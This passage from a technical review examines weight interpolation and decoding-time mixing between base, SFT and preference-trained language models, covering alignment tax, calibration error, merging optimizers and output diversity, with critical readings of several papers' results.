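Interpolating weights thus differs from retraining with a stronger penalty by two approximations. The interpolated weights approximate a token-by-token mixture of the two models' outputs, and that mixture approximates the ideal distribution over whole responses.

### Decoding-time realignment

Liu and colleagues tested the second approximation on its own by mixing outputs directly. Their method, *decoding-time realignment* (DeRa), runs the SFT model and the preference-trained model on the same text, averages their logits using the share λ, and picks each token from the result. The user can change λ for each request without retraining.

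"Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models" first tests DeRa on a small model rewarded for writing summaries of a fixed length. It trains one model with η = 0.1 and compares that model's DeRa mixtures with models retrained at the corresponding penalties. The two sets of models earned similar rewards and produced summaries of similar lengths.

A more realistic test used summaries of Reddit posts, with λ from 0.5 to 10. A value above 1 extrapolates beyond the tuned model and corresponds to a weaker penalty than the original. A judge model, PaLM 2, compared the summaries of 1,000 posts, and the DeRa mixtures and retrained models generally won about equally often. Both sets of results showed that the original penalty was too strong, so DeRa found a better setting without retraining. On a second measure, how often a model gave a higher probability to the summary that people preferred, DeRa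 stayed close to the retrained models at small λ and diverged from them as λ grew.

The text deteriorated at large λ. Liu and colleagues asked a version of PaLM 2 to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding anything. With weights close to the starting model's, it added arguments. At λ = 2 it added fewer, and at λ = 5 it copied the list word for word and became incoherent. These are single example outputs, not a measured trend.

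Liu and colleagues used a mixture to guide the retraining of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model trained with DPO. On MT-Bench, a set of 160 conversational questions that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, the DeRa mixture at λ = 0.5 scored nearly as well as the tuned model, so they retrained Zephyr with twice the penalty. The retrained model scored 7.23 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.37 for the original. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the SFT model solved 36.5%, the original Zephyr 12.7%, and the retrained version 30.0%. The stronger penalty recovered most of the lost mathematical ability while slightly lowering the MT-Bench score. However, the 30.0% is the retrained model's score and does not show what a mixture would have scored on GSM8K.

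Like any output ensemble, DeRa doubles the computation, and it also doubles the memory. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes avoiding this by training a single model to reproduce the mixture's token probabilities, which moves the overhead from inference to training. Interpolating the weights avoids the overhead altogether.

Liu and colleagues also interpolated Zephyr's SFT and preference-trained weights, which takes less compute than DeRa, and compared the two methods on MT-Bench. Weight interpolation worked but scored worse. The comparison covers only one pair of models and one benchmark, but it tests the first approximation directly because both methods mixed the same two models. It suggests that the logits of a 7-billion-weight model do not change in exact proportion to its weights, but change regularly enough for the mixtures to be usable.

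### Better than both parents

In some of Hu and colleagues' experiments, a mixture answered more questions correctly than either the base model or the instruct model. None of these explanations predicts when this will happen. A line without a barrier can be flat or slope steadily from one model to the other, with no peak in between. Under the ideal formula for preference training, the expected value of the trained reward can only rise or stay the same as λ rises from 0 to 1, so a mixture cannot earn more of that reward than the tuned model does.

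Accuracy on a knowledge test is a different quantity and can peak in the middle. Suppose that the correct answer to a question is X, and that the two models give these probabilities:

| Model | X (correct) | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Tuned | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Mixture (λ = 0.5) | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.34 |

When two models are both wrong but give different wrong answers, the correct answer can still score highest in their mixture. This gain requires the models to make different mistakes, and how often a base model and its assistant do so has to be measured. Averaging can also turn a correct answer from one model into a wrong one.

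Hu and colleagues state that they have no formal theory of why mixtures that beat both parents keep appearing. They suggest that a theory might come from the geometry of the loss landscape or from Bayesian model averaging, which combines the predictions of many plausible models. For now, experimenters cannot calculate from the two sets of weights whether such a mixture exists or which λ would produce it, so they have to test several values.

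## Recovering knowledge lost in preference training

Preference training can lower a model's scores on tests of knowledge and reading, and interpolation may recover some of the loss. Lin and colleagues tested this on a small open model and compared interpolation with eight other remedies. They interpolated between the SFT model and the preference-trained model, so their method can only undo losses from the last stage of post-training.

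### What preference training cost

Lin and colleagues chose OpenLLaMA-3B, which has about 3 billion weights, because it takes little compute to train and its pre-training data are public. They first did supervised fine-tuning on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, then trained the model on a dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless responses.

For the second step, Lin and colleagues mainly used *rejection sampling fine-tuning*. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, and a reward model scored them. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring response to each prompt and started the next round with the resulting model.

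They measured what the model lost in three areas. For commonsense questions they used the percentage of correct answers, and for translation from French to English they used BLEU, which measures how much the output overlaps with a reference translation. For reading comprehension they used the F1 score on SQuAD and DROP. F1 combines precision, the share of the response's words that appear in the correct answer, with recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the response:

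F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

As reward rose from about 5 to almost 7, reading comprehension scores fell from roughly 17 to roughly 11 on a scale of 100, and translation scores fell from roughly 30 to roughly 5. Commonsense accuracy rose at first and then dropped, but it stayed close to 54%, so this result is weak evidence about forgetting.

These drops may reflect a changed style of answering rather than lost knowledge, and Lin and colleagues' scores cannot separate the two. Suppose the correct answer to a question is "1912" and the model writes "It sank in 1912". Recall is 1, but precision is only 1/4, so F1 is 0.4. A model that writes longer answers therefore scores lower even if it has lost no knowledge. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) notes that preference-trained models often write much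 longer responses and sometimes switch languages unexpectedly, which would also hurt a translation score. Either kind of change is a problem for someone who needs short answers or plain translations, but a better prompt might also fix a change of style.

### Interpolation and its rivals

Lin and colleagues interpolated the weights of the linear layers, which make up most of a language model. They compared this method with several established ways of limiting forgetting, seven of which appear in the table.

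| Remedy | How it limits forgetting | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Ends preference training before the last round | 2, 4, 6 or 8 rounds |
| L1 penalty | Penalises the absolute size of weight changes | Five strengths |
| L2 penalty | Penalises the squared size of weight changes | Five strengths |
| LoRA | Restricts the form that weight changes can take | Ranks from 16 to 512 |
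| Distillation | Penalises outputs that differ from the SFT model's | Three strengths |
| KL penalty | Penalises probabilities that differ from the SFT model's | 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 |
| Replay | Mixes pre-training text into preference training | 0.25 to 4 times as much text as preference data |

The eighth remedy was a moving average of the weights during training, which also belongs to the methods that average as they train.

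The L1 and L2 penalties replace the training objective with

E[r(x, y)] − c · ‖θ − θ₀‖

where θ₀ is the SFT model and c sets the strength. An L1 penalty tends to leave many weights unchanged, while an L2 penalty mainly discourages large changes.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, represents the change to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. A 3,000 by 3,000 matrix has 9 million weights, but a rank-16 change to it has only 2 × 3,000 × 16 = 96,000 numbers to learn. When Lin and colleagues applied LoRA only to the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, they needed rank 512 to reach a reasonable reward. Rank 16 worked well once they also applied it to the attention blocks, which carry information between tokens.

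To test remedies that change the training, they first ran ordinary rejection sampling until the reward settled, saving the best responses. They then fine-tuned the SFT model on those responses with each remedy in place. Most of the competing methods therefore learned from the same kind of high-reward responses, so the comparison doesn't depend on how well each one explored.

Every remedy recovered some of the lost ability but sacrificed some reward. Interpolation had a better Pareto front than nearly all the others, whatever settings they used. Similarly, Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging worked better than more careful fine-tuning for image classifiers.

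This result is surprising because a penalty applied during training can affect each weight differently, whereas interpolation shrinks every change by the same factor. Interpolation also takes much less compute to tune, because λ, unlike the penalty strength, can be changed without another training run.

Interpolation also worked with two other preference-training methods, DPO and PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF). Mixtures from rejection sampling consistently had a better trade-off than mixtures from DPO, but Lin and colleagues warn that this comparison is unfair to DPO, which does not directly optimise the reward they measured.

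The evidence is limited because the main experiments used one 3-billion-weight model, which had low reading scores even before preference training. A reward model, rather than people, also judged the quality of the responses. Lin and colleagues later found similar trends in 7-billion-weight models using a different, publicly available preference model as the judge, so the result is less likely to depend on one reward model.

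### Replay won on one test

Replay is the most direct remedy because it keeps training the model on the material it might forget. Ouyang and colleagues used a form of it for InstructGPT, with partial success.

Lin and colleagues could test it because OpenLLaMA's pre-training data are public. Replay beat interpolation on reading comprehension but lost to it on commonsense questions and translation. They think the replayed sample was too small to cover everything the model had learned. The preference data contained 400 million tokens, so the largest replay sample had about 1.6 billion, compared with 1.2 trillion in the full pre-training set. That is about 0.13% of the total. (Lin and colleagues give 0.03%, which is the share for 400 million tokens.)

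If Lin and colleagues' explanation is right, replay protects the abilities that the sample exercises. A developer who cares about one known ability could choose the sample to match it, but they sampled at random and did not test this. Unlike interpolation, replay also requires the pre-training data, which most developers do not publish.

### Interpolation against the KL penalty

Under the ideal formula for preference training, interpolating and strengthening the KL penalty should give the same trade-off. In Lin and colleagues' PPO experiments, a stronger penalty recovered some reading comprehension, but interpolation gave a much better trade-off.

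One reason may be that PPO was far from ideal. In theory, a weaker penalty always allows a higher reward. Over more than 20 runs, Lin and colleagues found that this held only for penalties between 0.05 and 0.3. With anything weaker, the model collapsed before it reached the highest reward, suddenly refusing to answer or breaking off mid-sentence. When this happened, they had to restart training from an earlier checkpoint. They also ran PPO with three random seeds and kept the best model.

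Part of the advantage may therefore come from avoiding further unstable training runs. But interpolated weights only approximate the mixture in the theory, which could also make the two methods differ. Lin and colleagues did not separate these causes, and they plotted this comparison only for reading comprehension.

### What α = 0.2 means

Lin and colleagues write their coefficient as α and recommend α = 0.2, which they say consistently reduced the alignment tax without hurting reward. There is a problem with this recommendation. Their formula for the mixture is

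(1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ

where θ₀ is the SFT model and θ the preference-trained one. Read literally, α = 0.2 would be 80% SFT model, and it would be strange for such a mixture to keep all of the reward that preference training had added.

The plotted rewards fit the opposite meaning. Reward ranges from about 5 to about 7 along the whole path, and mixtures with α between 0.2 and 0.4 earned about 6.6 to 7.0. Over the wider range of α from 0.1 to 0.6, the lowest reward is about 6.0.

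If α is the share of the SFT model, the drop in reward is easy to explain, because the mixtures at 0.5 and 0.6 contain the most SFT model and should get the lowest reward. If α is the share of the preference-trained model, the mixture at 0.1 would have to cause the whole drop. But the first set of plots included mixtures with α = 0.2 in the first third of the layers and 0.1 in the rest, and their reward was about 6.6 or more, so reward would have to collapse over the small step between those mixtures and the one at 0.1.

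So α = 0.2 almost certainly means 20% SFT model and 80% preference-trained model, which is λ = 0.8. A result on Zephyr-7B supports this reading, since a mixture with an average α of 0.2 won slightly more comparisons against GPT-4 than the fully tuned model did.

Under the ideal formula, λ = 0.8 is like raising the KL penalty by a quarter, while λ = 0.2 is like multiplying it by five. A user who applied the recommendation with the printed formula would probably undo most of the preference training. At α between 0.2 and 0.4, reading comprehension was between about 14 and 16.5, compared with roughly 11 at the end of preference training, so the mixtures recovered a good part of the lost comprehension and lost only a little reward.

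### Losses that begin earlier

Lin and colleagues describe the problem as forgetting pre-trained abilities, but their interpolation starts from the supervised fine-tuned model, which may already have lost some of those abilities.

Fu, Cai and colleagues, in *Disperse-Then-Merge*, found that scores on standard knowledge and reasoning benchmarks tend to fall late in supervised fine-tuning. They suspected that biases in the training data were partly responsible. To reduce these biases, they split the instruction data into portions, trained a separate model on each and merged the models into one. This worked better than several more sophisticated methods.

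Averaging might help because it shrinks changes that the models don't share. If four models learn from different portions of the data, a change that only one picked up from quirks in its portion shrinks to a quarter of its size in the average, while a change that all four share, such as learning to follow instructions, keeps its full size. Averaging wouldn't remove a bias that runs through the whole dataset.

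Irsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) instead interpolated between the base and instruct models in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*. Their method, *partial adaptation*, scales down the change that post-training made to the base model.

Weakening the instruction tuning materially improved few-shot learning on a benchmark of classic language tasks, across several model families and sizes. It also somewhat lowered scores on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following in which a judge model compares a model's responses with those of a reference model.

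An instruct model's weaker few-shot performance may come from forgetting pre-training knowledge or from becoming too conversational, according to Irsoy and colleagues. After a few labelled reviews and an unlabelled one, a base model will probably supply the missing label. An instruct model may start to discuss the review instead, even if it knows the correct label. In that case, interpolation restores the model's tendency to continue a pattern rather than lost knowledge, and the gain may be smaller when a user simply asks a question.

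The best λ therefore depends on how people will use the model. A smaller λ may help a program that sends the model long lists of examples, but it would make a chat assistant worse at following instructions. The trade-off isn't always strict, since some of Hu and colleagues' mixtures were more accurate than both parent models.

### Merging at every training step

Lu and colleagues at Alibaba also began by merging finished models. Merging an SFT model with its preference-trained version raised the average score on language benchmarks above that of either parent, but scores fell significantly on two tests of response quality, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. They also found that stronger KL penalties in DPO improved the benchmark scores and lowered the two quality scores.

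They argue that a single merge can only trade one model's abilities for the other's, so it is hard to find a mixture that beats both models on everything. One mixture did beat both on their benchmark average, but it didn't keep the full gains from preference training.

Merged models may also write worse in ways that average scores miss. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* covers sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion weights and reports that merging can make text degenerate even when overall performance appears to improve. This is a reason to read a mixture's outputs, but the paper does not show how often plain interpolation causes the problem, because its experiments also include extrapolation and merging methods such as TIES and DARE-TIES.

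Lu and colleagues tried to avoid the trade-off by merging at every step of preference training. An ordinary training step adds a small update Δ to the current weights θ. Their first idea was to merge the result with the SFT model each time. If we leave out the deletion of some changes that their merging methods also involve, and give the SFT model a small weight w, this is

θ_new = (1 − w) · (θ + Δ) + w · θ_SFT

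Each step would then end with a small interpolation back towards the SFT model. In practice, Lu and colleagues found that this version was unstable and hard to train. They replaced it with the *Online Merging Optimizer*, whose update is

θ_new = θ + (1 − w) · F(Δ) + w · F(τ)

Here τ = θ_SFT − θ_base is the whole change that supervised fine-tuning made to the base model. In the OnDARE version, F keeps each entry of its input with a fixed probability p and sets it to zero otherwise. A larger w gives the SFT change more influence.

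The two rules look similar, but the first pulls the weights back towards the SFT model, more strongly the further they move away. The second adds a little of τ at every step, wherever the weights are. Preference training starts from the SFT model, which already contains all of τ, so the second rule pushes the weights past that model in the direction that supervised fine-tuning took them. The method grew out of interpolation, but its final form therefore also extrapolates. With w = 0.0001 and p = 0.5, 1,000 steps would add about 1,000 × 0.0001 × 0.5 = 5% of τ.

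Lu and colleagues also built a version called OnTIES, where F keeps the largest numbers instead of random ones. If the training update and the SFT change would move a weight in opposite directions, OnTIES keeps only the larger of the two. Ordinary DARE enlarges the surviving numbers to make up for the deleted ones, but neither version does this because it made training over many steps numerically unstable.

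Lu and colleagues tested the optimizers mainly with DPO on about 61,000 pairs of responses that GPT-4 had ranked. They used Qwen1.5 and Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion weights, and evaluated them on MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2.0 and 12 benchmarks of mathematics, coding, reading comprehension, knowledge and other abilities. They report that OnDARE had better overall results than all the regularization and offline merging methods they compared it with, and that their optimizers also worked with other preference-training methods.

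Another method that averages during training is Elastic Reset, from *Language model alignment with elastic reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023). It keeps a moving average of the model's weights, which changes more slowly than the model itself:

average_new = (1 − g) · average + g · θ

where g is a small number. From time to time it resets the model to this average and the average to the starting model. The resets pull the model back without adding a penalty to the reward. Lin and colleagues included a moving average from this work among their eight rivals, and interpolating the finished models had a better trade-off. They describe the rival only as a moving average, so their result may not apply to the full method with resets.

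Methods that average during training need a new run for every setting, and the Online Merging Optimizer also keeps a copy of τ in memory. If Lu and colleagues' results hold for larger models, merging at every step may be worth the extra training runs and memory to a developer who is already planning preference training. Someone who has only the released checkpoints would have to train the model again to use it.

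## Calibration and accuracy between base and instruct models

Lin and colleagues measured the alignment tax as lost reading comprehension and translation scores. Hu and colleagues, who interpolated starting from the base model, also measured calibration. They concluded that a mixture of base and instruct weights can answer more questions correctly than the instruct model while being much less overconfident.

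### Models and tests

The experiments used the released base and instruct versions of eight models: Gemma-3 with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion, and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. They interpolated between the weights of each pair, mostly with SLERP, at λ from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1.

Three of Hu and colleagues' tests are multiple-choice, which lets them measure ECE as well as accuracy. A model's confidence is the probability it gives to the option it ranks first. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. GPQA has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that non-experts struggle with even when they can search the web. BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) is a set of 23 tasks, such as logical deduction, that need several steps of reasoning. A fourth test uses the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of competition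 problems. The model writes out a solution to each, and Hu and colleagues measured only accuracy.

### Overconfidence in the instruct models

The table gives MMLU-Pro results for the two released versions and the equal mixture. It leaves out the smallest Gemma, whose base model scored 11.2%, where guessing would score about 10%.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, λ = 0.5 | Accuracy, instruct | ECE, base | ECE, λ = 0.5 | ECE, instruct |
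|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 27.9 | 30.6 | 29.8 | 0.024 | 0.272 | 0.642 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 42.4 | 44.1 | 39.8 | 0.024 | 0.265 | 0.533 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 49.4 | 51.9 | 47.8 | 0.037 | 0.219 | 0.478 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.7 | 29.0 | 28.1 | 0.055 | 0.113 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.1 | 36.4 | 32.8 | 0.044 | 0.122 | 0.469 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6 | 45.5 | 43.1 | 0.063 | 0.148 | 0.451 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 32.7 | 36.5 | 37.7 | 0.059 | 0.049 | 0.191 |

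ECE rose in all seven models, whether accuracy rose or fell. Hu and colleagues attribute this to higher confidence. On GPQA, the average confidence of the three larger Gemma models rose from around 40% to over 90%, while their accuracy stayed near one third.

The ECE figures fit this. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE. For the instruct version of Gemma-3 12B on GPQA, this sum is 33.6 + 59.7 = 93%. On MMLU-Pro, it is 93% for the instruct model and about 71% for the equal mixture, which was right 44% of the time. Mixing halved the calibration error, but a user who relied on the mixture's confidence would still be badly misled.

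Studies disagree about which stage of post-training harms calibration. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023), instruction tuning harmed calibration significantly and RLHF added little further harm. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, followed two 7-billion-parameter models through their training. One became more confident at every stage. The other, which became the chat model Zephyr, kept the base model's calibration through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then grew much more confident during DPO. Interpolating between the SFT model and the final model would therefore recover most of Zephyr's lost calibration but less of the other model's.

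### Gains along the path

At λ = 0.5, the mixture was more accurate on MMLU-Pro than both the base and instruct models in six of the seven pairs. Its ECE was between a quarter and a half of the instruct model's.

For the 12B and 27B Gemma models, Hu and colleagues report that the best mixtures scored more than 4 points above the instruct models, which had fallen behind their base models on this test. The gains over the base models were 1.9 and 2.5 points. The mixtures were better than the instruct models on both accuracy and ECE, but their ECE was much higher than that of the base models.

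For Llama-3.1 8B, by contrast, the mixture at λ = 0.7 scored 37.5% on MMLU-Pro with an ECE of 0.054, better than the base model on both measures and nearly as accurate as the instruct model. On GPQA the same mixture scored 33.0% with an ECE of 0.065, compared with 29.1% and 0.320 for the instruct model. The base model scored 31.5% with an ECE of 0.058, so almost all of the mixture's improvement over the instruct model on GPQA came from reversing the harm done by fine-tuning.

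Mixing did lower accuracy when models had to write out solutions. The equal mixture of Gemma-3 27B solved 52.6% of the MATH problems, compared with 63.1% for the instruct model. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 28.7% and 49.0%, and even at λ = 0.9 the mixture solved only 35.8%. A developer who chose λ from MMLU-Pro scores alone would not see this loss.

### A jump at the end of the path

Much of the change happens between λ = 0.9 and λ = 1. Llama's ECE on MMLU-Pro stayed between 0.048 and 0.064 for every mixture, then jumped to 0.191 for the instruct model. The accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B climbed to 37.8% at λ = 0.9, then dropped 5 points at λ = 1.

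Hu and colleagues do not explain these jumps. If mixing weights approximately mixes the two models' scores, the results should change gradually. The models' outputs may really change abruptly near the instruct model, or the prompting may have differed. If the released instruct models were tested with a chat template and the mixtures were not, part of the mixtures' advantage would come from the prompt. Hu and colleagues describe their prompting only as the standard configuration of a public leaderboard, which leaves the question open. Running the instruct model through the same merging and testing process at λ = 1 would settle it.

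Such a difference could explain nearly all of Llama's rise in ECE, but not Gemma's, because the 12B Gemma model's ECE had already reached 0.43 at λ = 0.9.

### Choosing λ on the test questions

Hu and colleagues choose the best λ by its scores on the same questions they use to report accuracy, and they describe no separate set for choosing it. The highest of nine noisy scores tends to be an overestimate, so their peak results are probably somewhat inflated.

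Fixing λ at 0.5 for every model removes this bias. The table below compares the equal SLERP mixture with the more accurate of its two parents.

| Test | Pairs where the mixture beat both parents | Largest gain over the better parent |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 6 of 7 | 3.6 points |
| GPQA | 4 of 7 | 1.2 points |
| BBH | 2 of 7 | 1.6 points |

MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so chance moves a score by around half a point, and four of the gains are well above that. The GPQA scores move in steps of about 0.08 points, which implies roughly 1,200 questions and a chance error of about 1.4 points, and none of the GPQA gains exceeds that. The claim that mixtures beat both parents therefore has good support on one of the three tests.

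The calibration result is more consistent. At λ = 0.5, the mixture had a lower ECE than the instruct model for all seven pairs on all three tests.

### Model size and merging method

Hu and colleagues' MMLU-Pro results only loosely support their claim that merging becomes much more effective and predictable as models grow. The peak gain over the instruct model was 0.8, 4.4 and 4.1 points for Gemma models with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights. For Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, it was 1.3, 5.1 and 2.8 points, so the middle model gained most. The Llama model, with 8 billion weights, gained nothing.

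They also report that the best λ settles at around 0.4 to 0.5 in larger models. This held for Gemma on MMLU-Pro, but the best values for the three Qwen models were 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, and Gemma-3 27B did best on GPQA at 0.7. A default of 0.5 looks like a reasonable compromise, though the best value varies among large models. The largest model in the study has 27 billion weights, so the trend could change in bigger ones.

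The merging method made little difference. For Gemma-3 12B on MMLU-Pro, SLERP and linear averaging never differed by more than 0.2 points of accuracy or 0.002 of ECE. DARE-TIES did slightly worse, by up to one point. With only one tuned model in the merge, DARE-TIES has no conflicting changes to resolve.

### Would temperature scaling do the same job?

Suppose an overconfident model scores option A 3 points above option B, which gives A a probability of 95%. Temperature scaling divides both scores by a number T. With T = 3.3, the lead shrinks to 0.91 and the probability falls to 71%.

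Interpolation has an effect similar to temperature scaling, because mixing two models' weights approximately mixes their scores. If the base model scored every option equally, the mixture would have the same probabilities as the instruct model with T = 1/λ, so λ = 0.5 would correspond to T = 2. In practice the base model scores some options higher than others, which can change which option ranks first.

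Hu and colleagues argue for interpolation over temperature scaling because temperature scaling cannot improve accuracy, needs a set of labelled questions for each task, and cannot improve open-ended writing. For the last point, they cite their results on the diversity of outputs.

The first reason is correct, but it matters only where mixing improves accuracy. On GPQA and BBH it often did not.

The second is weaker. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* used one temperature for all its tasks. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) fitted a more flexible form of temperature scaling on one general instruction dataset and applied it to other tasks, including MMLU. He and colleagues proposed using the base model's well-calibrated predictions to set the instruct model's temperature, which needs only a few examples per task. Interpolation also needs labelled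 questions if a developer wants the best λ instead of a default.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, fitted a temperature to Gemma 3 12B, one of Hu and colleagues' models, using two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities. With T = 3.3, its ECE was 0.09. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. On these questions, the model's confidence distinguished correct from wrong answers well but was mainly too high overall, which a temperature can correct. Two-choice questions are much easier than MMLU-Pro, so this ECE is not comparable with the mixtures'.

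Hu and colleagues did not report results for a temperature-scaled instruct model, so their study does not show how much of the calibration gain requires interpolation. A fair comparison would temperature-scale both the instruct model and the interpolated model on the same held-out questions.

### A test with free-form answers

In *EpiCaR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on different models, Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They trained these with STaR, in which a model writes solutions to problems and then learns from those that reached the right answer. After three rounds on mathematics problems, they interpolated between the starting and trained models.

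They measured confidence differently, because the models wrote out their own solutions. They asked each model whether its answer was correct and used

confidence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

The table shows the mixture picked as best for each model. The last two columns give the ECE after temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on 500 separate questions.

| Model | Accuracy, mixture | Accuracy, trained | Scaled ECE, mixture | Scaled ECE, trained |
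|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.515 | 0.515 |
| Llama-3 3B | 7.6 | 7.4 | 0.318 | 0.344 |
| Llama-3 8B | 13.7 | 13.5 | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 42.0 | 38.2 | 0.072 | 0.102 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 42.6 | 43.2 | 0.168 | 0.154 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 48.1 | 49.5 | 0.122 | 0.117 |

After scaling, the mixture was better calibrated than the trained model in two cases, worse in two and the same in two. No mixture beat both parent models by more than 0.6 points of accuracy, even though Yeom and colleagues, like Hu and colleagues, reported the best λ for each model.

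This is not a replication of Hu and colleagues' work. STaR changed most of these models only slightly, so there was little damage to repair. The exception was Qwen-3 4B, whose unscaled ECE rose from 0.093 to 0.273. Its mixtures showed an ordinary trade-off in which accuracy and ECE both generally rose with λ.

The benefit of interpolating may therefore depend on how much harm the training did. It also depends on how well calibrated the starting model was. Llama-3 8B had an ECE of 0.496 on this measure before any STaR training, so moving back towards it could not restore good calibration.

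### What multiple-choice ECE measures

A model's confidence in a multiple-choice answer depends partly on whether it expects to answer with a letter at all. He and colleagues separate the two:

P(letter | question) = P(letter | question, answers with a letter) · P(answers with a letter | question)

He et al. found that base models were underconfident on multiple-choice questions when they saw no worked examples, because they gave a low probability to starting their response with an answer letter. If a model gives that a 20% probability and would then choose B 60% of the time, the raw probability of B is only 12%, although the model is fairly sure of it. Base models were well calibrated when they saw five examples, while tuned models were overconfident in both cases. Expected calibration error (ECE) therefore partly measures familiarity with the format.

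*Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?* (2024) found that the effect of post-training on calibration varied with how calibration error was measured. Under the strictest measure, which counts the confidence in every option and not just the first choice, calibration got worse in every model on every task.

Low ECE on MMLU-Pro is weak evidence that a model will express doubt in a written answer, because free text has no fixed options and readers see words instead of probabilities. One alternative is to sample several answers and use the share that agree as the confidence. Hu and colleagues object that an overconfident model will repeat the same wrong answer, and that each extra sample requires more computation. Yeom and colleagues found that the method worked well for the starting Llama-3 8B, whose answers still varied. With 30 samples, its accuracy on 500 mathematics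 problems rose from 9.8% to 23.6%, and the ECE of this confidence measure was 0.047. Yeom and colleagues did not test the method on a released instruct model, where Hu and colleagues' objection would apply.

Interpolation can also make calibration worse. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) interpolates between the released and fine-tuned versions of a model that makes decisions in a single pass without writing text. The equal mixture was 6.9 points more accurate than the average of the two versions, but less accurate than the tuned model. The tuned model had an ECE of 0.04, and the mixtures' ECEs ranged from 0.029 to 0.312. The mixtures all used the temperature fitted to the tuned model, so a developer who changes λ may need to refit the temperature.

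## Diversity of outputs along the path

Post-training makes a model overconfident, which also makes its writing less varied, so interpolating towards earlier weights should restore some variety along with some calibration. Researchers have tested this on open-ended prompts, mathematics problems and music, using a different path each time. Only the experiments on open-ended prompts and survey-style questions interpolate between a base model and its instruct version.

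### Measuring diversity

The most direct way to measure diversity is to count distinct answers. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) draws ten responses to each prompt and groups equivalent ones. Two responses belong to different groups if a user who has seen one would still benefit from seeing the other, so two wordings of the same joke count as one. According to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs by hand and used 1,000 of them to train the classifier that does the grouping. They found that 20 leading language models were much less diverse than human writers, and that larger models were often less diverse than smaller ones from the same family.

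A count can mislead, because ten irrelevant responses are ten distinct answers. NoveltyBench therefore also measures utility. A reward model rates each response, and any response that repeats an earlier one earns nothing, as *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025) describes. Later responses count for less, to reflect a user's limited patience. With the discount of 0.8 that *String Seed of Thought* (2025) reports, this gives

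utility ∝ Σ 0.8^(i−1) · u_i

where u_i is the rating of response i and the sum leaves out repeats. If all responses have the same rating, ten distinct ones earn about 4.5 times as much as one response repeated ten times. High utility can thus come from good answers or from many different mediocre ones.

Next-token entropy is easy to compute, but it counts synonyms as different outcomes. Embedding distance better reflects differences in meaning. An embedding model maps each response to a vector, with similar vectors for similar responses, and the distance between two responses is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A distance of 0 means the vectors point in the same direction.

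When answers are right or wrong, researchers often use *Pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability ρ, then

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)^k

Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first problem and never the second. Both have an average Pass@1 of 50%, but the first model's average Pass@4 is 94%, while the second model's is still 50%.

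### Why a higher temperature is different

The easiest way to get more varied responses is to raise the temperature. Like interpolation, this evens out the probabilities, but when the two models are mixed, the base model influences which tokens gain probability. In this example, tokens A and B are both good continuations and C is a mistake. The mixture row uses the geometric average of the two models' probabilities, which interpolation approximates.

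| Model | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting (λ = 0) | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Tuned (λ = 1) | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Tuned, temperature 2 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Mixture (λ = 0.5) | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

A higher temperature cannot separate B, a good alternative, from C, a mistake, because the tuned model gives them the same probability. The mixture raises B to 12% and leaves C at about 2%. This advantage depends on the starting model giving good alternatives more probability than bad ones. If the starting model often makes mistake C, interpolation will bring that mistake back.

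### Open-ended prompts

Hu and colleagues ran NoveltyBench on mixtures of the base and instruct versions of Gemma-3 12B. They used its 100 hand-written prompts, which range from factual questions with several correct answers to creative writing. Along the path, the average number of distinct answers ranged from roughly 2 to 9 out of ten, and average utility from roughly 0.9 to 1.7. The instruct model's answers were repetitive, and the base model's were varied but unfocused. Some mixtures had both high utility and many distinct answers.

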